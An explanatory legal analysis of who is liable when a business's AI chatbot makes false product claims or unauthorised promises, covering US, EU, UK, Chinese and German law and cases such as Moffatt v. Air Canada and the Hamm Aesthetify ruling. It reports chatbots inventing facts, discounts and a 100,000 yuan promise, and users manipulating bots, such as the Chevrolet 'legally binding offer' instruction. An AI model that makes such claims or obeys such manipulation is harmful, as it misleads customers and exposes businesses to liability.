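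The proposal could even create a new risk for shops. Arnold & Porter warns that it may reach companies that fine-tune and deploy other firms' models. El and Zou's experiments suggested that training a model to win sales can produce a few more false claims as a side effect. The sales training is deliberate but the false claims aren't, so it is unclear whether the FTC would call this steering. Customers presumably expect a shop's agent to be built to sell, which makes that goal less of a secret, but they don't expect it to give false information about a product's fabric.

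Sayyed, one of several critics of the proposal, accepts the footnote on hallucinations but thinks the FTC has assumed its main premise. The FTC relies on slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed regards as puffery, and offers no survey showing that consumers read a specific promise into them. It also cites a figure that users accept AI answers without fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance but doesn't show what people expect about a model's training. For the shirt shop, reliance matters more, because it makes it harder to argue that a reasonable customer would have double-checked the answer.

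Others object on free-speech grounds. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that building a useful model always involves human choices, so the FTC has no neutral version to measure distortion against. They compare the proposal to requiring newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a government-approved disclaimer. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that major AI companies already warn in their terms that outputs may be wrong. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the whole statement, which it says exceeds the agency's powers and serves a political agenda.

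The proposal also suggests that federal law overrides state laws that would force AI companies to deceive consumers. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, but Sayyed and ICLE both doubt that this law conflicts with federal law. Sayyed notes that a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users how doing so affects the answers.

These objections would not help the shirt shop much. ICLE accepts that false factual claims in advertising can violate Section 5, and the three free-speech groups accept the FTC's authority over marketing claims. They dispute how far the FTC can control what a general-purpose chatbot says about the world. A shop's answer to a potential buyer about its own shirt is much closer to ordinary advertising.

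The FTC (2026) approved the request for comments by a 2–0 vote and accepted them until July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A final version would explain how the FTC intends to apply the existing test. It wouldn't create new legal duties, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) points out.

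### Suits by competitors and under state law

Only the government can enforce the FTC Act, so a rival shirt maker would sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. That section covers misrepresentations of the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of goods. The rival has to show a false or misleading statement of fact that is material and has deceived, or could deceive, a substantial part of its audience. It must also show actual or likely harm to its sales or reputation, but it doesn't have to prove intent. If the statement is literally false, as "100% organic cotton" is for a polyester blend, courts generally don't require a survey to show that it misled people.

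The hard requirement to meet is that the statement must appear in "commercial advertising or promotion". In *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi USA* (2002), a New Jersey shop complained that staff at Fendi's New York store had disparaged its goods to customers. It had evidence of 27 such remarks in a market of thousands of customers, and the federal appeals court in New York held that they weren't distributed widely enough. A single chat answer would clearly fail on that reasoning. But the number required depends on the size of the market. In *Seven-Up v. Coca-Cola* (1996), another appeals court accepted that sales presentations to a handful of bottlers could qualify, because the industry had so few buyers.

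The shirt shop's agent may say "organic cotton" to hundreds of people who ask about the same shirt. A rival could argue that the agent is repeating one promotional message, much like a sales script. The shop would reply that each conversation was separate and that the wording varied. The outcome would probably depend on the shop's chat log, which the rival would normally have to sue to get.

Unlike the FTC, a rival suing under the Lanham Act usually has to prove that the claim is false, not just that the seller had no support for it. One appeals court made an exception in *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), saying that a court may treat a completely unsubstantiated claim as false. An invented attribute seems a good candidate for that exception, at least in the states that court covers.

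Every state also has a consumer protection statute, and most let customers sue. New York's covers conduct aimed at consumers that is materially misleading and causes injury, even if the seller didn't intend to deceive. It doesn't cover disputes unique to the two parties. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), New York's highest court found that a bank's dealings with two pension funds could qualify because the bank had treated them like any other customers opening an account. A shop's AI agent usually treats all customers alike, so the fact that a chat is private should be less of an obstacle here than under the Lanham Act. In California, private plaintiffs must prove that a claim is false, and only public authorities can demand that the seller substantiate it.

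### One wrong answer in Europe and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is similar to the FTC's test. A practice is misleading if it either contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer through its overall presentation, and is also likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer here means someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The directive lists a product's composition among the relevant facts, so it clearly covers a claim like "100% organic cotton". Like American law, it allows exaggeration that nobody takes literally.

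A few practices are unlawful regardless of their effect on consumers. One is falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. If the agent made up an approval from a textile-testing institute, an authority wouldn't have to show that the claim influenced anyone.

Under the directive, a court or authority can require the seller to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. Unlike under the American doctrine, the seller doesn't automatically lose because it lacked the evidence when it made the claim. The claim about the second shirt, whose cotton turned out to be organic, would therefore probably pass in Europe.

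The EU's Court of Justice has also decided whether one wrong answer to one customer is enough to count as deceptive. In 2010 a customer of UPC Magyarország, a Hungarian cable company, wanted to cancel and asked what period the latest bill covered. UPC said it ran until February 10, 2011, so the customer canceled from that date. The bill actually covered only the period to January 10, and UPC demanded another 5,243 forints. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, about €85.

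In its 2015 judgment in case C-388/13, the Court held that an isolated error can be a commercial practice, contrary to the opinion of its adviser, Advocate General Wahl. UPC had argued that it made a single administrative mistake, without intent, that affected one person, but the directive sets no minimum number of errors or affected consumers and doesn't require intent. The Court was concerned that a customer would find it extremely difficult to prove that the same company had misled other people. It also made no difference that the customer could have found the right date elsewhere.

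The UPC case is very close to the shirt shop's. A customer asked a direct question, and the company gave a specific wrong answer that affected the customer's decision. If the agent's words count as the shop's own, falsely telling one customer in a private chat that a shirt is "100% organic cotton" is enough to be a misleading practice. The Court's concern about proof applies even more strongly to chatbots, because customers can't see one another's conversations. A warning to check the product page would probably not help the shop much, since UPC's customer could also have checked. Authorities can consider the small scale of an error when they set the penalty.

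The judgment matters for support agents as well as sales agents because the directive also covers what a company says after a sale. UPC's customer had signed up long before asking the question. A customer who already has the shirt may ask about its fabric to decide whether to return it.

The UK carried the directive's rules into its own law in 2008 and replaced them in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The new Act keeps the average-consumer test and the required link to a purchasing decision. It prohibits false or misleading information about a product, a trader or anything else relevant to that decision, so it covers an agent's errors about both fabric and refund terms. Under the old rules, the Court of Appeal held in *R v X Ltd* (2013) that a single incident can be a commercial practice, depending on the circumstances. A British regulator could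 therefore reasonably argue that one false chat answer breaks the new Act, although it would be more likely to focus on an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

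## What a misled customer can recover

A regulator can act against a false product claim even if nobody lost money because of it. A customer who wants compensation has to bring their own case, usually in tort, for a careless statement, or in contract, for goods that don't match the seller's promises. The best-known chatbot case was a tort claim about an air fare.

### The Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers, 2024). The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot told Moffatt that people who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page stating that Air Canada didn't accept requests after the trip.

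Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction on November 17. After months of emails, an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and had no lawyer. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement made without reasonable care, on which someone reasonably relies and loses by it. Canadian law breaks this into five elements, and Rivers found all of them:

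1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.
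5. The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though commentators often treat it as the airline's own argument, as Hinojosa does in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. Rivers rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

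Rivers set the damages at C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and a bereavement fare of C$380 each way plus taxes and charges. An Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the C$380 figure by phone, and the airline offered no other. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02.

The tribunal made two C$10 errors in its calculation, both of which reduced Moffatt's damages. It added the two ticket prices to C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and put the first ticket's reduced fare at C$474.23 instead of C$464.23. On the tribunal's own figures for each flight, the damages should have been C$670.88.

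Rivers's choice of market value made a much bigger difference. The usual measure in such a case is the price paid minus the market value. Moffatt had paid the going rate for a last-minute ticket, so a stricter tribunal might have found no loss on that measure. Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the market value and so gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had promised, which is closer to how damages work for a broken contract.

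The decision doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. Air Canada also defended itself badly. An employee represented the airline and relied on its tariff, the airline's standard contract terms, but didn't file the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that Air Canada hadn't proved a contractual defense. An airline that filed its terms might have done better.

Nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked either. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been repeating a scripted answer rather than hallucinating. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, complains that the tribunal said little about why the airline was negligent. Rivers explained why Moffatt could trust the chatbot, but not what Air Canada should have done differently when building or testing it.

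### Proving that the shop was careless

A language model will sometimes be wrong however carefully a shop sets it up, so one false answer doesn't prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered this problem in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce would look for carelessness in how the system was designed, tested and deployed rather than in the output itself. It also thinks a court would probably treat what a chatbot says on a business's website as a statement by or on behalf of that business. The taskforce's view isn't law, although English judges have adopted its earlier analysis of cryptoassets.

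This approach is fair to a careful shop but hard on the customer, because the shop holds nearly all the evidence. The customer would need the shop's test results, its instructions to the agent and its record of earlier complaints. A shirt shop that knew about its agent's 2% error rate and did nothing would probably look careless, but a shop that tested the agent every week and corrected each error it found might not.

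In English law, a customer who bought something because of the seller's false statement doesn't have to prove negligence. The Misrepresentation Act 1967 instead requires the seller to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it.

That rule is awkward to apply to an AI agent. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, points out that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. Nobody at the shirt shop believed that the shirt was organic cotton, and the catalog listed it as 60% polyester. Read literally, the Act would make the shop liable no matter how well it had tested the agent, though a judge might resist that result.

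### Suing on the contract

A customer who sues in contract usually doesn't need to show carelessness. In the United States, the main rule is section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose sales rules every state except Louisiana has adopted. A seller gives an express warranty when it states a fact about the goods to the buyer and that statement becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Puffery creates no warranty, but an agent's claim of "100% organic cotton" does if a court treats the agent's words as the shop's.

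The shop's best defense is probably its terms of sale, which often say that they are the entire agreement. If a court accepts that the customer agreed to this, section 2-202 of the Code can prevent the customer from using an earlier statement to contradict the written terms. The order page may well say "60% polyester, 40% cotton", which the chat answer contradicts. A court might still doubt that a shopper who clicked "buy" meant to give up the right to rely on the answer they had received two minutes earlier. The customer also has to complain within a reasonable time of discovering the problem, or the warranty claim fails.

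Under EU Directive 2019/771, goods must match the description in the contract. They must also have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect, taking into account any "public statement" by or on behalf of the seller, particularly in advertising or on labels.

A chat answer to one person isn't public in the ordinary sense. But if the agent repeats an error to hundreds of people, the customer could argue, as a rival would under the Lanham Act, that it counts as advertising.

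Whether the answer counts as a public statement rarely matters to the customer. Someone who asks what a shirt is made of, gets a specific answer and then buys it can argue that the answer is part of the contract's description. This may even be the better argument, because the directive doesn't give sellers the defences it allows for public statements. A seller isn't bound by a public statement if it shows that it couldn't reasonably have known about the statement, that it had corrected the statement in a comparable way before the sale, or that the statement couldn't have influenced the purchase.

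The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 also requires goods to match their description, and public statements about them count when their quality is judged. Online sellers must clearly state a product's main characteristics just before the customer orders, as CMS notes, and the Act makes such information a term of the contract. The shirt buyer could therefore have two conflicting descriptions from the same shop, one in the chat and one at the checkout.

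Under the Act, a change to this information has no effect unless the customer and the trader expressly agree to it. The customer could argue that "organic cotton" came first and that they never agreed to polyester. The shop would say the checkout page was the only official description. I expect courts to be more sympathetic to the customer if the page showed the fabric in small print.

British customers also have separate rights against misleading actions. Trading Standards Wales gives the example of a trader who says a used car has had one previous owner when it has had more. The customer can undo the purchase, get a discount or claim damages, according to Business Companion, a government-backed guide to trading law.

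### Promises the shop never meant to make

A chatbot can give a false description of goods that the customer has bought. It can also offer a discount or refund that the business never approved, and the business may then refuse to honor it.

Hinojosa would settle these disputes with agency law. An agent has actual authority to do what the business has allowed. It has apparent authority to make a promise if the business has led customers to reasonably believe it may do so. A shop that puts its name on a chat window and labels it "customer service" does much to create that belief. American agency law normally reserves the word "agent" for persons, so a court would apply the doctrine to an AI by analogy.

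Apparent authority has to come from something the business did, so a chatbot's own claim to have it isn't enough. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a "legally binding offer", according to the AI Incident Database. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The Tahoe's list price started at about $60,000, according to *Chevy Dealer Chatbot Sells $80k Tahoe for $1*. The dealership withdrew the offer, as Futurism reported, and dropped the chatbot. No court ruled on whether the offer was binding.

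Bakke would almost certainly have lost, because a buyer can't usually hold a seller to a price the buyer knows is a mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com* (2005), six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers at S$66 each from a website that should have charged S$3,854. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that there was no contract, because the buyers knew about the error.

Even an innocent buyer sometimes loses. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a car dealer's newspaper advertisement listed a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the sale, although the buyer hadn't known about the mistake.

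The 2026 British discount dispute is closer, though no court decided it either, and the only account comes from the shop owner's anonymous Reddit post. According to dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, the customer spent an hour with the chatbot, had it demonstrate percentage calculations and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer wrote it in the comments on an order of more than £8,000 and paid a deposit. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

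The owner probably had the better case. The customer had coaxed the chatbot into the discount, and the rejected code was a clear warning. Under English law, an online order is normally an offer from the customer, which the shop can refuse. The deposit complicates this slightly, since the customer could argue that the shop accepted the order by taking it. Hinojosa, who favors holding businesses to their chatbots' promises, also considers this dispute easier to resolve because of how the customer behaved.

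A business has much less excuse for revoking an offer if the offer was sensible and the customer did nothing odd. In *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026), a dealer's chatbot offered Zack Giacomelli enough for his BMW X3 to pay off his loan, but the dealer soon phoned to revoke the offer. Giacomelli had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake, and a dealer's representative would normally discuss buying back cars.

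The shirt buyer is in a similar position. Many shirts are organic cotton, so a reasonable customer wouldn't be suspicious of the answer. Asking "This is organic cotton, right?" may make a false answer more likely, but it is an ordinary question and hardly manipulation.

### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has refused to hold a company to its AI's promise. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. On June 29, 2025, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, the app replied that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. After Liang showed it the university's official admissions information, the app replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou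 Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim. It gave four reasons why the promise didn't bind the company:

- An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company hadn't used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
- Social and commercial custom didn't yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
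- Nothing showed that the company had indicated it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

Liang's claim over the inaccurate information failed too. The court required proof of fault and found no fault, because the company had displayed prominent warnings and used retrieval to improve accuracy. Liang also had no evidence of loss, and the court found that the error hadn't affected his application decisions.

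Two law firms date the ruling differently. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* puts it in January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) puts it in December 2025. The CTILS article cites a court post of December 29 saying that the judgment had already taken effect, so the ruling must have been made in December or earlier. Neither side appealed. The full judgment wasn't public in February 2026, so these accounts rely on what the court released about it.

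The companies in this ruling and *Moffatt* were in very different positions, which limits how far the rulings can be compared. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares, while the Chinese company's general app was asked about a university the company didn't run. Customers have much more reason to rely on an agent that a shop presents as its customer service, so the court's third and fourth reasons are weaker in that situation.

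The second reason is harder to apply to a shop. Sookman cites an older American case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer, reasoning that a computer acts only on the information and direction its programmers give it. The shirt shop supplies the catalog and the instructions, but nobody there wrote the claim "100% organic cotton".

The China Consumers Association made a similar distinction in August 2026. It said that the output of general AI services isn't a seller's formal promise, and put customer-service agents that businesses deploy themselves in a separate category, according to *下周AI客服新国标实施，企业先检查这6件事，你的AI客服合规了吗？* (2026) on the Chinese finance site 中金在线. A voluntary national standard for such agents took effect on September 1. Wu Yansong, who helped draft it, told 人民日报 (*被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？*, 2026) that a business can't refuse to keep a promise simply because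 an AI made it. That is Wu's opinion, and a court could disagree.

The standard might even help some businesses. It lets an agent explain the rules on discounts, refunds and compensation, but says a human or a set procedure should give the final confirmation (*AI客服“转人工”难？*, *People's Daily* overseas edition, 2026). Once customers know this, a business could argue that relying on the agent's word alone was unreasonable. That argument would be much weaker for a false claim about a shirt's fabric, because the standard lets an agent introduce products without human confirmation.

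### What the shirt buyer would get

In this example, the customer paid $40 for the shirt, a fair price for a polyester blend. The same shirt in organic cotton would be worth $60. The figures are invented, and the table uses dollars throughout to make the rules easier to compare.

| Claim | How the law measures it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, on the usual measure | Price paid minus market value | $0 |
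| US express warranty, if the customer keeps the shirt | Value as promised minus actual value | $20 |
| EU price reduction | Price cut in proportion to the lost value, here one third | $13.33 |
| UK discount for a misleading action | 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the price, depending on seriousness | $10 to $40 |
| Returning the shirt for a refund | Price paid | $40 |

The first row shows how generous Rivers was to Moffatt. The shirt buyer paid $40 for a shirt worth $40, so they would recover nothing under the usual tort measure, even though they didn't get what they wanted. If the shirt caused a rash, medical costs could increase the claim considerably.

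The conditions for a refund vary by jurisdiction. A British customer can reject a misdescribed shirt within 30 days, or undo the purchase within 90 days because of the misleading action. In the EU, the shop normally gets a chance to repair or replace the goods first, and the customer can't cancel over a minor defect. An American customer who has already accepted the shirt has to show that the wrong fabric substantially reduces its value to them. Some American states also set a minimum award under their consumer protection laws. In New York it is $50, so a customer who proved an injury could get slightly more than the price of the shirt.

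Most people who notice the polyester on the label will return the shirt. Online shoppers in the EU and the UK can normally do this within 14 days without giving a reason. Moffatt had a screenshot of his chat, but few people save a chat about a shirt, so customers who find out later may have no proof of what they were told.

Moffatt also had far more money at stake, and waited 15 months from the first refund request to the decision. If a shirt buyer had to pay the same $125 in fees and could recover them only by winning, a $20 claim would be worth bringing only if the chance of winning were at least 86%. The minimum would be 76% for a $40 claim, and it was about 16% for Moffatt's C$650.88. These calculations don't include the value of the customer's time.

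## When the bot's words count as the company's own act

A shop can't be liable for its agent's false answer unless the law treats that answer as the shop's own statement. Lawyers call this attribution. The tribunal in *Moffatt* dealt with it in a few lines, and the court in Hangzhou refused to attribute a general-purpose app's answer to the company behind it. The most thorough treatment so far comes from a German case in which a clinic's chatbot claimed that two doctors had qualifications they didn't have.

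### Three answers about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

Aesthetify is a German company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors call themselves "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick", according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Both are doctors, but neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognized further training and passed an exam.

On April 3, 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "specialists in aesthetic medicine", and its answer to a third question was "specialists in aesthetic treatments". The last two titles do not exist. All three answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

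The clinic later told the court that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's website texts and FAQs, none of which called the directors specialists. That account can't be complete, because the texts were stored in a database of the kind that retrieval systems search, and the underlying language model must have been trained on far more text. The website had also advertised specialist titles held by other doctors, some of whom had since left. The chatbot may have transferred those titles to the directors, but nobody established the cause.

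A week after the answers, a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent the clinic a warning letter. It demanded €260 in costs and a written promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it. The clinic immediately switched the chatbot off and had it changed. It admitted that the answers were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it refused to sign the promise or pay. The association sued, and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted everything the association had asked for (case 4 UKl 3/25).

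### The chatbot as a third party

German unfair competition law bans misleading "commercial acts" by a business. The clinic's main defense was that the chatbot's answers weren't the clinic's acts. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it would say. The clinic added that nobody could tell whether the wording of the questions, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the errors.

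The court held that a business can act through software. It relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about an online service that put together contracts from customers' answers. Nobody at that company read the answers or chose the clauses, but the company was still acting. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract service had used passages written by people, while the chatbot may have composed its own. They didn't think this mattered, because both programs handled requests without human help and each company had decided to use its program.

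That comparison is not entirely convincing, because someone chose the wording of the contract clauses, but nobody at Aesthetify decided to call the directors specialists. The 2021 decision supports the idea that a company can act through a program, but it is much weaker support for the idea that the company has made every statement the program generates.

The court's argument about control therefore matters more. After the warning letter, the clinic's contractor added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt". It also installed a keyword filter that removed the word from finished replies, and the false answers stopped. To the judges, this easy repair proved that the clinic had decisive influence over how the chatbot talked to customers, even though it didn't choose each answer. They treated the chatbot as a technical means of communication under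 the clinic's control.

American federal courts don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent, because that could discourage repairs. But the plaintiff can use the repair to prove control if the defendant denies having any, as Aesthetify did. Leaving the chatbot alone would hardly have helped the clinic, because the chatbot would have kept misleading patients after a written warning.

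The courts in Hamm and Hangzhou started from a similar premise and reached opposite results. The Hangzhou court reasoned that an AI couldn't make a promise on the company's behalf because it isn't a legal person. In Hamm, the chatbot wasn't a third party, so the clinic, Aesthetify, couldn't shift responsibility to anyone else. The difference makes sense given what each program was for, since Aesthetify had put its chatbot on its own website to tell patients about its services.

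### Foreseeing the error

The clinic also argued that a careful business would have had no reason to expect these answers. It cited German cases about companies, such as online marketplaces, whose services other people use to break the law. Those companies only have to take possible and reasonable precautions. The court held that these cases didn't apply because the clinic had broken the law itself. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the clinic could have foreseen the error.

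The judges then explained why the clinic would have lost even under its own test. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, especially after years of news stories about botched treatments. The clinic knew this, since it advertised its other doctors' titles. It at first denied doing so, and admitted it only in a filing dated eight days before the hearing. The court also applies particularly strict standards in health care. The repair was easy, so the clinic could reasonably have made it before launch.

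This second reasoning helps in judging other businesses because it depends on what customers are likely to ask. The shirt shop must expect questions about fabric, so it would have trouble arguing that the claim "100% organic cotton" was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if a customer asked whether the buttons contained nickel and the agent made up an answer. A court might also be more forgiving about a shirt than about a medical procedure.

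### The contractor and the skeptical customer

Aesthetify said a contractor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot. This didn't help, because German unfair competition law makes a business liable for violations by its employees and contractors. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether Aesthetify or Curia had made the mistake. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), Marian Klingebiel of the law firm Unverzagt interprets the judgment to mean that even correct programming doesn't protect a company from liability for its chatbot's false statements.

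The clinic's last defense was that the answers couldn't have affected anyone's decision, because customers know that AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were accurate. The court replied that general experience does not show that customers distrust chatbots and check their answers. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to disbelieve the answers.

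The judges cited no survey for their view of consumers, and a clinic might well install a chatbot that patients distrust if it saves the staff enough phone calls. But the clinic had no evidence for its view either. Patients who know that AI can be wrong still don't know that a particular answer is wrong, and this answer sounded like something the clinic would know about its own directors.

### The order and the appeal

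The court banned Aesthetify from giving its directors any of the three titles in its dealings with consumers. For each culpable breach, the company faces a fine of up to €250,000, and its directors face up to six months in detention if it doesn't pay. It also has to pay the €260 with interest and the costs of the case. No patient received any money, and the association didn't have to find a patient the chatbot had misled.

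The repair came too late to avoid the order. German courts presume that a business will repeat a violation, and normally only a signed promise not to repeat it, with a penalty for breaking that promise, removes the presumption. Aesthetify could probably have ended the dispute in April 2025 by signing one and paying €260.

The judges left open whether a different rule should apply when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. They considered the three questions neutral, although the first contained the exact title that the chatbot then confirmed. "Is this organic cotton?" would presumably be neutral too. "This is organic cotton, right?" is closer to a leading question, and Bakke's instructions to the Chevrolet chatbot went far beyond one. Because the court raised the point while discussing which precautions would have been reasonable, it is unclear whether a leading question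 could also defeat its main argument, under which precautions are irrelevant.

The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions about attribution were new. In June 2026 the judgment wasn't yet final, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). A party has one month to appeal after it receives the full judgment, so by December the clinic had almost certainly either appealed or accepted the result, but there seem to be no reports of which it did. If the case reaches the Federal Court, its judges may ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the directive behind the German rule, and the answer would bind courts across the EU.

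Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar conclusion. Klingebiel thinks the principle could extend to other areas, including data protection and contract claims. That may be too optimistic for monetary claims, because under the same German statute a consumer must show that the business acted intentionally or negligently to get damages. The association didn't have to show this to get an injunction.

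### Utah's bar on blaming AI

Some American legislatures addressed the autonomy defense before any court had to. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) came first. It bars a company that violates a statute enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection from arguing in its defense that generative AI made the statement, committed the act or helped with the violation. The act's opening summary refers to liability for AI use that is "not properly disclosed", but the rule itself has no such condition, so it applies even when a company discloses that its chatbot is AI.

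The bar has moved twice since then. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* re-enacted it in May 2025, and it is now section 13-77-102, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter. The definition of generative AI has become a little narrower along the way. It now covers a system that

- has learned from data
- simulates human conversation with a consumer
- produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight.

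The shirt shop's chat agent fits this definition. A tool that writes the shop's listings probably doesn't, because it doesn't converse with anyone and an employee may check what it writes. Air Canada's chatbot would also have been outside the definition if it was repeating a script. In those cases, Utah's statute neither gives the company an excuse nor rules one out.

The statute has other limits. It applies only to laws that the division enforces, so it doesn't cover an ordinary negligence or contract claim. The state also has to prove the violation itself, which can be difficult. Utah's consumer sales law lists specific deceptive acts, such as claiming that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks. In the version reprinted in the 2024 act, a seller commits one of these acts only if it acts "knowingly or intentionally".

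The shirt shop could argue that it didn't know what its agent was telling customers. The bar on blaming the AI may not prevent this argument, because it is a different defense. The argument would be much weaker after the first complaint about the organic cotton claim. The state could also rely on the law's general ban on deceptive acts, which doesn't mention knowledge.

### California's broader bar

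California's AB 316, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has applied since January 1, 2026. It extends beyond consumer law and generative AI. If a plaintiff alleges that AI caused them harm, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the deployer, the supplier and the model developer. Because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff, it fits a claim by a customer who lost money better than one by a regulator acting for the public.

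The legislature was trying to prevent a problem rather than fix an existing one. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators, found no defendant that had used the defense successfully. It cited Air Canada's defense in *Moffatt* as a failed attempt.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but feared it would bar any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The Assembly approved the amended bill by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

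Because these defenses remain available, California's law is much milder than the Hamm judgment. If a Californian customer sued the shirt shop for negligence, the shop couldn't argue that its agent had acted alone, but it could argue that nobody would have expected this answer, or that the supplier's faulty retrieval was mostly to blame. Aesthetify tried both arguments in Hamm and lost. Neither American statute declares that an agent's words are the company's own. A court would have to decide that under ordinary law, and as of June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no American decision like the German one.

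### British and New Zealand guidance

Regulators in Britain and New Zealand have taken much the same position as the Hamm court, but without a case before them. The British regulator, the CMA, published guidance on March 9, 2026 that treats an AI agent like an employee. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, which would be £500,000 for the shirt shop if it had yearly sales of £5 million. The CMA warns that a business may also have to compensate customers.

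The CMA expects a business to test its agent before launch, or to check that the supplier has done so. It also wants "a human in the loop". For customer service, this means that someone with suitable experience regularly reviews the agent's conversations, but doesn't have to approve each answer. If the agent keeps getting a product's features wrong, the business should quickly change the agent's instructions, especially if the agent talks to many people or to vulnerable customers.

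The CMA doesn't promise that following all this advice will protect a shop from liability. It warns that slow repairs may lead to a violation, but also that a business is ultimately responsible for anything illegal its agent does. Testing and quick repairs would presumably help the shop when the CMA decides whether to act and how large a fine to impose.

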